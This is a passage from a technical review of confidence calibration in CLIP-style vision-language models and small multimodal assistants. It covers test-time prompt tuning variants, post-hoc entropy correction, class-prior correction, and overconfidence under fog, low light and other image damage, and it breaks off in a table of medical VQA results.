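Medical training data usually improved calibration, but not always. MedCLIP's ECE on chest X-rays was 24 points in-domain and 29 under shift, apparently because its confidence was low and nearly constant. Its accuracy and ECE imply an average confidence of 50% on one X-ray dataset and 33% on the other, which match an even split of probability across two classes and three classes, respectively.

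In-domain results did not help predict which calibration method would work best on shifted data. For 30 pairs of model and shifted dataset, Sharifdeen and colleagues ranked the methods by ECE before and after the shift and computed Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The average was −0.06, and no pair showed significant agreement. A hospital that picks the method best calibrated on its own images therefore has little reason to expect that method to be the best at another hospital, and would need labelled images from there to find out.

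## Can calibration be repaired at test time without labels?

A hospital with no labelled images of its own cannot fit a temperature or compare calibration methods, but it can still adapt CLIP using the unlabelled images it wants to classify. The best-known method for doing this is test-time prompt tuning (TPT), introduced in 2022 to raise accuracy. TPT also makes CLIP badly overconfident, and most later work tries to limit this overconfidence.

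### Tuning a prompt on one image

TPT turns the words "a photo of a" into adjustable vectors, as CoOp does, but tunes them separately for each test image:

1. TPT makes 63 altered copies of the image, such as random crops.
2. CLIP computes class probabilities for the original and for every copy.
3. TPT keeps the most confident predictions and averages them.
4. It moves the prompt vectors one small step in the direction that lowers the entropy of this average.
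5. CLIP classifies the original image with the adjusted prompt, and the prompt then returns to its starting point for the next image.

Entropy measures how evenly the classes share the probability:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_N log p_N)

Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.90, while the more lopsided 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.61. Lowering the entropy concentrates probability on the leading class, and no step checks whether that class is right. With two classes, the slope of the entropy shows this directly:

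slope of H as g grows = −g × p × (1 − p)

Here g is the leading class's lead in score after division by the temperature, and p is that class's probability. The slope is negative for every positive lead, so lowering the entropy always widens the lead. Accuracy can still improve, because the copies together may favour the right class when the original image alone does not.

The measurements match the formula. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (Choi, Jang et al., 2026) found that tuning lowered entropy by an average of 0.50 when the answer was right and 0.44 when it was wrong. On textures, the tuned model's average confidence in its wrong answers was 61%. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2026) found that TPT left 83% of ViT-B/16's answers on ImageNet-A unchanged. Accuracy on those images therefore stayed the same, but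 average confidence rose by 12.9 points and ECE by 10.5.

Yoon and colleagues tested TPT on eleven datasets and found that it raised ViT-B/16's accuracy from 63.7% to 65.0% but raised its ECE from 4.4 points to 11.6. The ECE exceeded 21 points on textures and satellite images. It fell slightly on everyday objects, from 5.5 points to 4.5, because untuned CLIP is underconfident there and raising its confidence brings it closer to its accuracy.

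### Rewarding names that lie far apart

Yoon and colleagues had found that templates with high text feature dispersion tend to be better calibrated. Their method, C-TPT, adds dispersion to the tuning objective as a reward:

loss = entropy − λ × dispersion

C-TPT sets the weight λ to 50 for the eleven datasets and 20 for the shifted versions of ImageNet. With ViT-B/16, it lowered TPT's ECE from 11.6 points to 5.1 on the eleven datasets, while keeping accuracy at 64.8%, and from 12.0 points to 5.8 on shifted ImageNet. Untuned CLIP's ECE is still slightly lower, at 4.4 and 5.0 respectively, so C-TPT mostly removes calibration error that TPT introduced.

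C-TPT improves calibration on some datasets, which the averages don't show. Its ECE is 1.9 points on pets and 1.6 on cars, compared with over 4 on both for untuned CLIP. But it is 11.9 on textures and 13.2 on satellite images, where untuned CLIP has 8.5 and 7.4. The results are worse with RN50: C-TPT's ECE on shifted ImageNet is 12.1 points, compared with 7.5 for untuned CLIP.

C-TPT has a lower ECE than the untuned model on the eleven datasets when both average their scores over four templates (4.6 points versus 5.8). However, this averaging raises the ECE of untuned ViT-B/16, so C-TPT only brings it back to about what the untuned model has with a single template. On shifted ImageNet, C-TPT with four templates has a higher ECE than the untuned model (8.3 points versus 6.1).

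Yoon and colleagues also compared C-TPT with a method that needs labels. They fitted a temperature to TPT's outputs on the whole labelled ImageNet test set and applied it to the other datasets. This reduced TPT's ECE, but C-TPT's was lower on most datasets and on average. In a similar comparison by Jiang and colleagues, a temperature fitted in advance on labelled data cut TPT's ECE from 9.3 points to 6.3 on the eleven datasets and from 12.1 to 6.7 on shifted ImageNet. TPT's ECE on ImageNet itself was still 5.2 points with this method, so a better fit may have been possible.

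No single temperature could have removed all the error, because TPT adds very different amounts of overconfidence on different datasets. In tests by Jiang's team, the fitted temperature corrected too little on textures, leaving an ECE of 14.9 points, and too much on cars, raising the ECE from 1.9 points to 3.5.

### Angles and dimensions

Three successors to C-TPT keep TPT's entropy objective and replace the dispersion reward. O-TPT, by Sharifdeen and colleagues, penalises the squared cosine similarity between every pair of class names, which pushes the names towards right angles. *A-TPT* instead rewards the angle between each name and its nearest neighbour:

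reward = average over all names of the angle to the closest other name

The two objectives differ most for class names whose text embeddings are almost parallel. O-TPT's penalty, cos²θ, has slope −sin 2θ, which shrinks to zero as the angle θ does, so the penalty is weakest at separating the embeddings that most need it. A-TPT's reward grows at the same rate at every angle.

*D-TPT* (Han and Hwang, 2025) examines each class name's vector on its own instead of comparing the vectors of different names. Han and Hwang observed that one of the 512 dimensions has an outsized value in every text vector, and that a second dimension has one in every image vector. When they replaced the dominant text dimension with its average over the classes, the average ECE fell for both untuned CLIP and TPT. Their penalty converts the entries of each name vector into proportions with a softmax and pushes these toward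 uniform. This raises the vector's "dimensional entropy", which spreads the name's content over more dimensions.

The table gives accuracy and ECE as each method's developers reported them. The first three rows come from Yoon and colleagues.

| Method | ViT-B/16 accuracy, eleven datasets (%) | ViT-B/16 ECE, eleven datasets | ViT-B/16 ECE, shifted ImageNet | RN50 ECE, eleven datasets | RN50 ECE, shifted ImageNet |
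|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | 63.7 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| TPT | 65.0 | 11.6 | 12.0 | 11.7 | 16.7 |
| C-TPT | 64.8 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 12.1 |
| O-TPT | 64.4 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 9.7 |
| A-TPT | 64.9 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 7.8 |
| D-TPT | 64.7 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 5.9 | 8.1 |

O-TPT's calibration lead over untuned CLIP is too small to rely on. When Han and Hwang reran the methods under one setup, O-TPT's ECE with ViT-B/16 was 4.8 points on the eleven datasets and 5.1 on shifted ImageNet, compared with 4.3 and 4.9 for untuned CLIP. In the same runs, D-TPT was clearly better calibrated than untuned CLIP only on shifted ImageNet with ViT-B/16, where it raised accuracy by 0.7 points compared with TPT's 3.0. With RN50, D-TPT was worse calibrated than untuned CLIP on both benchmarks.

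Of the four methods that try to repair TPT, A-TPT has the lowest ECE in three of the four ECE columns, but Han and Hwang did not include it in their rerun. *A-TPT* claims a lower ECE than untuned CLIP on shifted ImageNet for both models, but the claim is false for RN50. With ViT-B/16, about half of A-TPT's advantage over O-TPT across the eleven datasets comes from satellite images, where its ECE is 3.9 points and O-TPT's is 13.0.

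That dataset has only ten classes, so the argument that right angles become impossible when classes outnumber dimensions cannot explain the gain. The embeddings of the class names also do not get near right angles to each other. Choi and colleagues measured a dispersion of 0.47 for O-TPT on textures, which corresponds to an average angle of about 40 degrees.

Choosing the strength of the reward is also difficult, because a user without labels cannot check which weight suits a new set of images. O-TPT uses a weight of 18 on the eleven datasets and 2 on shifted ImageNet, and C-TPT also changes its weight between the two. D-TPT uses one weight throughout.

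A method can also lower ECE without making confidence better at identifying mistakes. Han and Hwang computed the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all confidence thresholds. On the eleven datasets with ViT-B/16, it was 18.4% for untuned CLIP, 18.6% for TPT, 18.8% for C-TPT, 18.7% for O-TPT and 18.2% for D-TPT. TPT, C-TPT and O-TPT were more accurate than untuned CLIP but had larger areas, so their confidence must separate right answers from wrong ones slightly less well. On shifted ImageNet, all four tuned versions had slightly smaller areas than the untuned model.

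### Why spreading the names helps here but harms after CoOp

C-TPT improves calibration by spreading apart the text embeddings of the class names. After CoOp tuning, however, widely spread embeddings are associated with overconfidence on new classes. These findings are compatible because confidence depends on the embeddings' similarities to the image, not on the distances between embeddings. A similarity changes only when an embedding moves along the direction of the image vector, so embeddings can spread or bunch together in hundreds of other directions without affecting confidence.

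TPT can make CLIP far more confident while the text embeddings of the class names stay close together, because small changes in similarity have a large effect on the odds. At CLIP's usual temperature, increasing the leading class's cosine-similarity margin over a rival by 0.01 multiplies its odds against that rival by 2.7. On textures, Choi and colleagues measured a dispersion of only 0.32 after TPT, with an ECE of 21.2 points.

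C-TPT's dispersion reward probably helps largely by interfering with the entropy objective. TPT takes a single step with AdamW, whose first step changes each parameter by about the same amount however steep the loss is. A strong dispersion reward therefore cannot lengthen the step, but it turns the step away from the direction that raises confidence fastest. This would also explain why D-TPT works about as well as C-TPT even though Han and Hwang report that its dispersion is about as low as TPT's.

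CoOp makes 200 passes through labelled images, and nothing in its loss opposes the growth of the top class's score lead over the other classes. As that lead grows, the embeddings of the class names also spread apart. Dynamic Outlier Regularization limits this spread by keeping the embeddings of unrelated nouns where untuned CLIP puts them. The baselines also differ, since C-TPT looks good next to an overconfident TPT model, while CoOp looks bad next to untuned CLIP, which is fairly well calibrated.

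Han and Hwang's results from starting test-time tuning with a CoOp prompt support this account. The CoOp prompt alone had an average ECE of 5.2 points on the eleven datasets. TPT raised it to 18.6, and adding the dispersion reward lowered it to 10.0. Spreading the names thus reduced TPT's error even with a CoOp prompt, but the error was still higher than without tuning. The same was true of O-TPT and D-TPT, at 7.8 and 7.0 points.

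Spreading can still do harm where it separates two class names along the image direction. Fillioux and colleagues showed this with two kinds of crop land in satellite images. On that dataset, C-TPT and O-TPT both have ECEs of about 13 points, compared with 7.4 for untuned CLIP.

### Replacing the entropy objective, or undoing its effect

Choi and colleagues drop entropy minimisation altogether. They point out that TPT adjusts the average over altered copies but takes its answer from the original image, and that the two chose different classes for 20.9% of images. Their loss pulls the original image's probabilities p towards a target q built from the copies:

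loss = q₁ log(q₁ / p₁) + … + q_N log(q_N / p_N)

This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. If the copies disagree, q is spread over several classes and the tuned model becomes less confident. Before averaging the copies, the method divides each copy's scores by a temperature of 10 − 9.9 × its confidence. A copy with 50% confidence gets a temperature of 5.05, which flattens its probabilities heavily. Only copies with confidence above 91% have their probabilities sharpened.

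With ViT-B/16 on ten datasets, accuracy rose from 63.4% without tuning to 65.7%, and ECE fell from 4.7 points to 3.7. On shifted ImageNet, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 59.6%, and ECE fell from 5.0 points to 3.6. Unlike TPT, the method raised entropy on wrong answers, by 0.14 on average, and lowered it on right ones. Without the separate temperatures, the new loss gave an ECE of 6.2 points on the ten datasets, so the improvement in calibration depends on them. Choi and colleagues set their limits at 0.1 and 10 and did not test how sensitive the results are to that choice. They also did not test RN50.

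Jiang and colleagues correct the confidence after adaptation, without changing the adaptation itself. For each image, their method compares the entropy of the adapted prediction with that of untuned CLIP's prediction. If adaptation lowered the entropy, the method raises the temperature just enough to restore it to CLIP's value. Otherwise it changes nothing. The predicted class stays the same, so any gain in accuracy from adaptation is kept.

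They applied this to TPT and four other methods that adapt CLIP at test time. TPS shifts the vectors that represent the classes, TDA stores features of confidently classified test images, DPE updates class representations for both text and images, and DLAE adjusts the scores. The table gives ECE, in points, for ViT-B/16 on the eleven datasets. SaLS, from Murugesan and colleagues, restores the range of the scores instead of the entropy.

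| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, fitted temperature | ECE, SaLS | ECE, restored entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | 64.0 | 4.3 | – | – | – |
| TPT | 65.4 | 9.3 | 6.3 | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| TPS | 66.1 | 24.3 | 12.8 | 20.2 | 7.4 |
| TDA | 66.4 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 4.4 |
| DPE | 69.9 | 17.2 | 7.2 | 11.6 | 4.5 |
| DLAE | 70.9 | 13.4 | 4.2 | 8.3 | 3.8 |

The DPE and DLAE results are the best argument here for adapting at test time, because both methods raise accuracy by 6 to 7 points and, with restored entropy, have about the same ECE as untuned CLIP. On shifted ImageNet, DLAE is much more accurate than the untuned model (64.1% compared with 57.2%) but slightly worse calibrated, with a corrected ECE of 6.7 points compared with 5.0.

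The method assumes that untuned CLIP's uncertainty is about right. On everyday objects, untuned CLIP is underconfident. DPE lowered the ECE there from 5.1 points to 1.7, but restoring the entropy raised it to 5.4.

### Correcting a preference for certain classes

Some training-free methods also use the word "calibration" for a different problem. CLIP may choose some classes too often, either because its image vectors have drifted or because its text vectors favour certain names. Seol, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models*, correct both with a set of unlabelled images from the new domain:

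1. They sort the image vectors into overlapping groups with a Gaussian mixture model, which gives each image a degree of membership in every group.
2. From each image vector they subtract part of the average of the group centres, weighted by membership. This removes what the images of a domain have in common.
3. They average the resulting class probabilities over all images, giving confident predictions more weight, to estimate how strongly CLIP favours each class.
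4. They lower the scores of the favoured classes and raise the others.

With ViT-B/16, average accuracy on ten datasets rose from 64.6% to 68.7%, and on shifted ImageNet from 59.4% to 60.9%. Most of the gain came from the class correction. On the ten datasets, it reached 68.4% alone, compared with 67.0% for recentering the image vectors alone. The method still depends on some labels, because Seol and colleagues chose the number of groups and the recentering strength by accuracy on validation images.

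Han, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning*, make a similar class correction while images arrive one at a time. Label shift is a change in how common the classes are. Their method keeps a running estimate π of the class frequencies, which it trusts more as it sees more images, and divides CLIP's probabilities by it:

corrected p(i) = [p(i) / π(i)] / [p(1) / π(1) + … + p(N) / π(N)]

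ViT-B/16's accuracy rose from 66.0% to 67.3% on average over 13 datasets, and from 68.8% to 71.3% on ImageNet.

Suppose CLIP gives "annual crop land" an average probability of 0.8 over many satellite images and "permanent crop land" 0.2. For an image with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, dividing by these averages and rescaling gives 0.37 and 0.63, so the answer changes. This helps if the two kinds of land are equally common. But if four fifths of the images show annual crops, CLIP had no bias to correct, and the division would turn right answers into wrong ones. The correction by Seol's team also assumes that classes are equally common, which would be false in a hospital where most scans are healthy.

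Removing a class preference does not by itself match confidence to accuracy. Suppose a model chooses each of two equally common classes half the time, is right in 70% of cases and assigns 95% confidence to every answer. It has no class preference, but its ECE is 25 points. Temperature scaling could correct its confidence, but it does not change any answers, so it could not stop another model from choosing one class too often.

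The two problems overlap under the stricter definition of calibration, which covers the probability of every class. Under that definition, a class's average probability must match how often the class occurs, and a preference for some classes violates this. Correcting the preference could still raise or lower the ECE of the chosen answers, which neither Seol and colleagues nor Han and colleagues report. Their accuracy gains don't show that ECE improved, because the two can rise together. In tests by Jiang's team, TDA, which is also training-free, raised accuracy by 2.4 points while its uncorrected ECE rose from 4.3 to 7.5 points.

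## Does an assistant's confidence fall when the image degrades?

An assistant given a badly blurred photograph should state lower confidence or decline to answer. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (*Know What You do Not Know*, 2025) tested this on three proprietary assistants from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. They added noise, blur or JPEG compression to images at five strengths and asked for an answer with a confidence from 0 to 100%. Heavier damage lowered accuracy, but most stated confidences stayed between 80% and 100%, so ECE rose. When asked what was on a sheep, GPT-4V correctly named the tag on its ear with 95% confidence. With noise at the second of the five strengths, it answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence.

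ECE rose more steadily with the severity of the degradation on 29 hard questions about scenes in Japan than on 36 easy ones. A straight line explained 68% to 95% of the variation in ECE on the hard questions, but as little as 11% on the easy ones. With so few questions, one answer moves accuracy by about 3 points, so the results support the direction of the trend better than its size.

The assistants sometimes refused to answer when the image was heavily damaged. GPT-4V refused most often on blurred images and on hard questions, and it also had the lowest ECE, which led Borszukovszki and colleagues to conclude that refusing can improve calibration. Part of the improvement comes from leaving refused questions out of the ECE, as Xuan and colleagues also did. Refusals were rare on 13 very hard counting tasks, where they would have helped most. The assistants had to give a range that they were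 95% sure contained the true number. They refused only 11 times in 624 attempts, and in most tests fewer than a quarter of their ranges contained the number.

### Fog measured in metres

A label such as "severity 3" has no physical unit, so it doesn't tell a user how bad conditions must get before an assistant fails. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, replaced such labels with visibility in metres. In work from October 2026, they took 1,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, estimated the distance to each pixel with a depth model, and blended in grey fog:

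foggy pixel = t × original pixel + (1 − t) × fog colour, with t = exp(−3.912 × distance / V)

Fauzan and Surya repeatedly halved the visibility V, the distance at which an object keeps only 2% of its contrast, from 250 m to 1.95 m. At 13.8 m, a typical distance in the photographs, an object keeps 42% of its contrast when V is 62.5 m, 3% when V is 15.6 m and 0.1% when V is 7.8 m. They also made an underwater version, in which red light fades faster than blue.

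They then drew a red box around one object, over the fog to keep the box visible, and asked the assistant which of four names fitted the object. Token-probability confidence was the probability of the chosen option divided by the total for all four. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-2B in fog. The last two columns come from separate runs with a fifth option, either "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" or "I don't know". In the last row, a plain grey image replaces the photograph.

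| Visibility | Accuracy (%) | Token-probability confidence | Stated confidence | Chose "too unclear" (%) | Chose "I don't know" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| 62.5 m | 97 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 8 | 1 |
| 31.3 m | 92 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 18 | 3 |
| 15.6 m | 74 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 44 | 19 |
| 7.8 m | 38 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 85 | 53 |
| 1.95 m | 25 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 93 | 64 |
| Grey image | 26 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 85 | 45 |

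Between about 31 m and 4 m, accuracy falls from near normal to chance. Token-probability confidence also falls but levels off at about 0.8, and stated confidence hardly changes. The next table compares all five assistants, which have 2 to 5 billion parameters, at 1.95 m. Fauzan and Surya ran Gemma on only 600 of the images and Qwen3-VL-4B on only 400.

| Assistant | Accuracy without fog (%) | Accuracy at 1.95 m (%) | Token-probability confidence at 1.95 m | Stated confidence at 1.95 m |
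|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 99 | 25 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 98 | 24 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 96 | 29 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 99 | 31 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 85 | 25 | 0.38 | none readable |

Four of the five assistants were therefore guessing while their token-probability confidence averaged 0.68 to 0.84. SmolVLM2's confidence did fall with its accuracy, but it was too low on clear images, at 0.70 for an accuracy of 85%. Only Qwen3-VL-4B's stated confidence dropped much, from 0.95 to 0.61, which is still about twice its accuracy.

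A confidence threshold would have let many of these errors through. Across fog and water at visibilities of 15.6 m or less, about half of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers had a token-probability confidence of at least 0.9, and only 45% of those were right. Even when Fauzan and Surya told Qwen3-VL-2B to give a low number if the image was too unclear, its stated confidence at 1.95 m visibility was 0.96.

### The blind-spot width

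To measure how far confidence lags behind accuracy, Fauzan and Surya find two visibilities. At the first, accuracy has fallen halfway from its fog-free value to chance. At the second, confidence has done the same. The blind-spot width W is the logarithm of their ratio:

W = log₁₀(visibility where accuracy is halfway / visibility where confidence is halfway)

Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy had fallen halfway at 12.1 m. Its token-probability confidence had not fallen halfway even at 1.95 m, where the test ended, so the ratio is at least 12.1 / 1.95 = 6.2 and W is at least 0.79. For the other three overconfident assistants, the lower bounds on the ratio range from 6.4 to 7.2.

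The factor of 6.2 is a lower limit that depends on where the test ended. If Fauzan and Surya had stopped at 3.9 m, it would have been 3.1. Thicker fog would probably not have given an exact factor, because Qwen3-VL-2B has a confidence of 0.82 even on a plain grey image, well above its halfway point of about 0.63. The other three models also stay above their halfway points on a grey image, so their confidence levels off before falling halfway rather than getting there late.

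Fauzan and Surya could not verify the scale of the depth estimates, so the distance in "fails at about 12 m" may be wrong by some constant factor. The ratio W avoids this problem because the same factor would multiply both visibilities and cancel out.

### Offering a way to abstain

The abstain option worked much better than either kind of confidence. At 7.8 m in fog, the four overconfident assistants chose "the image is too unclear to decide" for 85% to 97% of the questions. The fog therefore strongly affects their output, even though asking for a confidence does not reveal this.

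Wording mattered most for Qwen3-VL-2B. With "I don't know" as the fifth option, it abstained on 53% of questions at 7.8 m instead of 85%, and underwater it never abstained on more than 30%. InternVL dropped from 97% to 85%, while Gemma hardly changed. SmolVLM2 chose "too unclear" for 96% of questions about clear photographs, so its abstentions are almost useless as evidence about the image.

Abstaining also loses right answers. At 15.6 m, Qwen3-VL-4B was right on 74% of questions when it had to choose a name, but it abstained on 64% when it was allowed to abstain. It was wrong on only 26% when it had to choose, so at least 38% of all questions were ones it could answer correctly but abstained on.

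When Fauzan and Surya changed the question to a yes-or-no one, such as whether the object in the box was a car, the four assistants chose "too unclear" at most 10% of the time at 7.8 m. In thick fog they answered "No" to nearly everything, with a token-probability confidence of 0.92 to 1.00. Perhaps they treat "No" as the right answer when no car is visible, in which case this version tests object detection more than calibration. InternVL's stated confidence, however, fell from 0.94 to 0.40.

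### Why standard fog tests missed the failure

Fauzan and Surya matched each of ImageNet-C's five fog severities to the visibility that gives the same image contrast. The five levels corresponded to about 110, 82, 67, 65 and 55 m, all well above the visibility at which accuracy collapses. Even at the highest severity, every assistant's accuracy was within 5 points of its fog-free value. In a test that used only these levels, the assistants would have seemed robust to fog and their high confidence would have seemed justified.

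The same severity also corresponds to different visibilities in different images, partly because ImageNet-C adds the same kind of haze to near and distant objects. Within a single severity, the equivalent visibility varied at least sixfold between images near the top and bottom of the range. The conversion is also approximate. Fauzan and Surya replaced their planned contrast measure after seeing that it gave visibilities that rose and fell with no clear order.

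### Confidence when an answer changes

*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open assistants, including Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, on 19 kinds of image damage at five strengths. Its benchmark, Bench-C, has 849 multiple-choice questions. The researchers converted each assistant's scores for the answer options into probabilities, then tracked how these changed for each question between the clean image and the damaged one.

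They measured the gap between confidence and outcome for each question instead of computing ECE. The gap is 1 minus the confidence for a right answer and the confidence itself for a wrong one. If an assistant is right with confidence a on the clean image and wrong with confidence b on the damaged one, the gap grows from 1 − a to b, an increase of a + b − 1. This increase averaged 0.679 when damage turned a right answer into a wrong one, so the confidences before and after damage must average about 0.84. The probabilities became slightly more even, with their entropy rising by 0.106 on a scale from 0 to 1.

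Confidence moved even less when the answer did not switch between right and wrong. It fell by about 2 percentage points on average for answers that stayed right and by less than 1 point for those that stayed wrong.

Damaging the images turned 23% of the originally right answers wrong. This rate would be lower on ordinary questions, because Sui and colleagues chose questions on which three small assistants gave varying answers under damage. The high confidence is more striking for this reason, since one would expect an assistant to be less sure of answers that change so easily.

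### Does confidence still separate right from wrong answers?

An assistant can be overconfident on average and still be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Ferdous tested this in July 2026 with Qwen2-VL-2B on about 100 food photographs, each with four possible labels. Ferdous degraded the photographs with six kinds of damage, at three strengths, to imitate the faults of phone photographs. The table gives some of the results.

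| Condition | Accuracy (%) | Error-detection AUROC, stated confidence | Error-detection AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 95 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Heavy motion blur | 93 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Strong glare | 87 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Moderate low light | 92 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe low light | 22 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Stated confidence averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. In severe low light it was still 0.87, although accuracy had dropped from 99% to 22%, and token-probability confidence fell by only 6 points. This is the condition, described earlier, in which a temperature fitted on clean photographs made the ECE worse.

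Token probability clearly did better under most of the milder damage, but the size of its lead is uncertain because there were so few errors. On the clean photographs, 99% accuracy means one wrong answer, so both AUROCs depend on the confidence given to that answer. Ferdous names four conditions in which the difference is statistically robust, but at least three of them have only one error each. The rows for glare, blur and moderate low light are better evidence, with 7 to 13 errors each.

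The drop to 0.62 in severe low light is weak evidence that the ranking failed, because 22% accuracy is no better than guessing among four options, and no confidence signal can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. The clearer fault is that average confidence stayed above 0.8. A second assistant, SmolVLM, gives better evidence of a ranking failure. It got 42% right in the same condition, about what one would expect if it recognised 23 of 100 dishes and guessed the rest. An ideal confidence signal would then have an AUROC of about 0.77, but SmolVLM's token probability scored 0.54.

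### Larger and compressed assistants

Developers often store an assistant's parameters with 4 bits each instead of 16 so that it fits on a cheaper computer. In a follow-up paper, *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous (2026) compared three versions of Qwen2-VL that each fit on a 16 GB graphics card. The figures are averages over the clean photographs and all 18 damaged conditions.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Replies with a readable confidence (%) | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
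|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, 16-bit | 90.4 | 99 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| 2 billion parameters, 4-bit | 88.8 | 64 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 7 billion parameters, 4-bit | 93.5 | 100 | 0.69 | 0.98 |

Compressing the small model lowered accuracy by less than 2 points but made its token probabilities much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The larger compressed model was best on every measure. Its stated confidence improved less than its token probability did, and in low light its stated confidence was barely better than chance. Ferdous did not test the larger model uncompressed, so compression may have harmed it too.

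ECE alone would have hidden most of this. The uncompressed small model's stated confidence had a lower ECE than its token probability (1.1 points versus 5.3), even though the stated confidence had a far worse AUROC.

Ferdous also set a token-probability threshold at which each compressed model answered 90% of the clean photographs, and applied the same threshold to the damaged ones. In severe low light, the larger model answered only 39% of the questions and got all of those right, though with only 39 answers, its true error rate could still be as high as about 7%. It also withheld about 41 correct answers. The small compressed model was less reliable in strong glare, where it answered 65% of the questions and got 18% of those wrong.

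The two studies give conflicting results for severe low light. The uncompressed 2-billion-parameter model got 22% right in the first and 60% in the second, on the same dataset with the same nominal damage. The gap is too large to be chance, and Ferdous does not explain it. The first study's most dramatic result may therefore depend on details of the set-up.

Token probability can be far less useful than in these tests. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) ran a 4-bit Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 open questions about undamaged images. The model's average confidence was 0.999 and its accuracy was 55.6%, which gives an ECE of 44.3 points. Some of the gap may come from strict marking, since Erol's text matching would count "couch" as wrong if the reference answer was "sofa". Erol concludes that this confidence cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, but did not compute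 an AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Small differences between values near 1 can still provide such a ranking.

Erol's test of damaged images measured accuracy but not confidence. On 100 mildly blurred images, the 4-bit model lost 3 points of accuracy and the 16-bit version lost none. That difference is too small to establish that compression makes an assistant more sensitive to blur.

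### When several inputs are damaged

Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, used 273 questions to test 14 models that accept text, images and audio. They dropped words from the text, added noise to the images and muted parts of the audio, and report that this damage worsened calibration as well as accuracy. Because they asked for confidence only as low, medium or high, their ECE depends on the number assigned to each rating and is not comparable with the other figures in this section.

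Combined damage usually reduced accuracy by less than the sum of the drops from each type of damage alone. It also made different models fail on the same questions. The number of questions that at least 10 of the 14 models got wrong rose from 17 with undamaged inputs to 122 under the strongest damage to all three inputs. Asking a second assistant to check the first is therefore less useful when the inputs are poor. Some of these questions had also become harder for people, whose accuracy on a checked sample fell from 97% to 76%.

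### How far do results on small assistants extend?

Larger assistants, like small ones, can state high confidence on damaged images. Borszukovszki and colleagues found this in three of the leading proprietary models of 2023 and 2024, and Ferdous and, separately, Fauzan and Surya found it in open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters in 2026. But how much confidence falls can differ even between similar models. Qwen3-VL-4B's stated confidence fell considerably in fog, but the 2-billion-parameter version's did not. One pair of models from one family cannot establish a trend with size.

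The evidence on token probability is narrower. In Qwen2-VL, the larger model's token probabilities were better at separating wrong answers from correct ones. In Qwen3-VL, the larger model's average confidence on images with thick fog was no lower than the smaller model's. These findings are compatible, because a model can give its wrong answers lower probabilities when the damage is moderate and still be far too confident when the image shows nothing. Neither result can be checked on a commercial assistant that returns only text.

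Kang and colleagues tested newer proprietary models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Heavy visual noise lowered accuracy by an average of 11.6 points in their six proprietary models and 11.3 points in the eight open ones, so the stronger models were no less sensitive to it. These results don't show whether calibration worsened, because a model's confidence can fall to match its accuracy. An ECE measured on a 2-billion-parameter assistant can't be used as an estimate for a frontier model.

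The question format also limits how far these results apply to everyday use. Except for the work by Borszukovszki and colleagues, these studies used multiple-choice questions to measure confidence on damaged images, and an assistant that must pick an option cannot say the image is too dark or ask for another photograph. Nearly all the damage was also artificial.

Training on damaged images is one possible remedy. Ferdous and, separately, Fauzan and Surya suggest another, which is to check brightness or visibility before the assistant receives the image, though neither study tested this. This check would not rely on the assistant's confidence, but its threshold would have to suit the assistant, because accuracy under the same conditions varies between models. In the same severe low light, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL still got 80% of the food photographs right, while the 2-billion-parameter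 versions got about 60%.

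## How overconfident are assistants on medical and other specialised images?

A sharp chest X-ray can still look unlike most of the pictures an assistant learned from. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight open assistants on such images in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (visual question answering). Their 2,012 questions cover 799 radiology images and come from three public datasets, VQA-RAD, SLAKE and VQA-Med-2019. A third of the questions need a yes or no, and the rest need a short free answer, such as the organ shown or the abnormality.

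Byun and colleagues measured confidence mainly by sampling 20 answers to each question and using a language model to group those that meant the same thing.

| Assistant | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence | ECE (points) | Error-detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56.2 | 0.86 | 31.6 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.5 | 0.94 | 34.0 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.1 | 0.95 | 30.7 | 0.60 |
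| InternVL3-2B | 55.4 | 0.77 | 22.7 | 0.75 |
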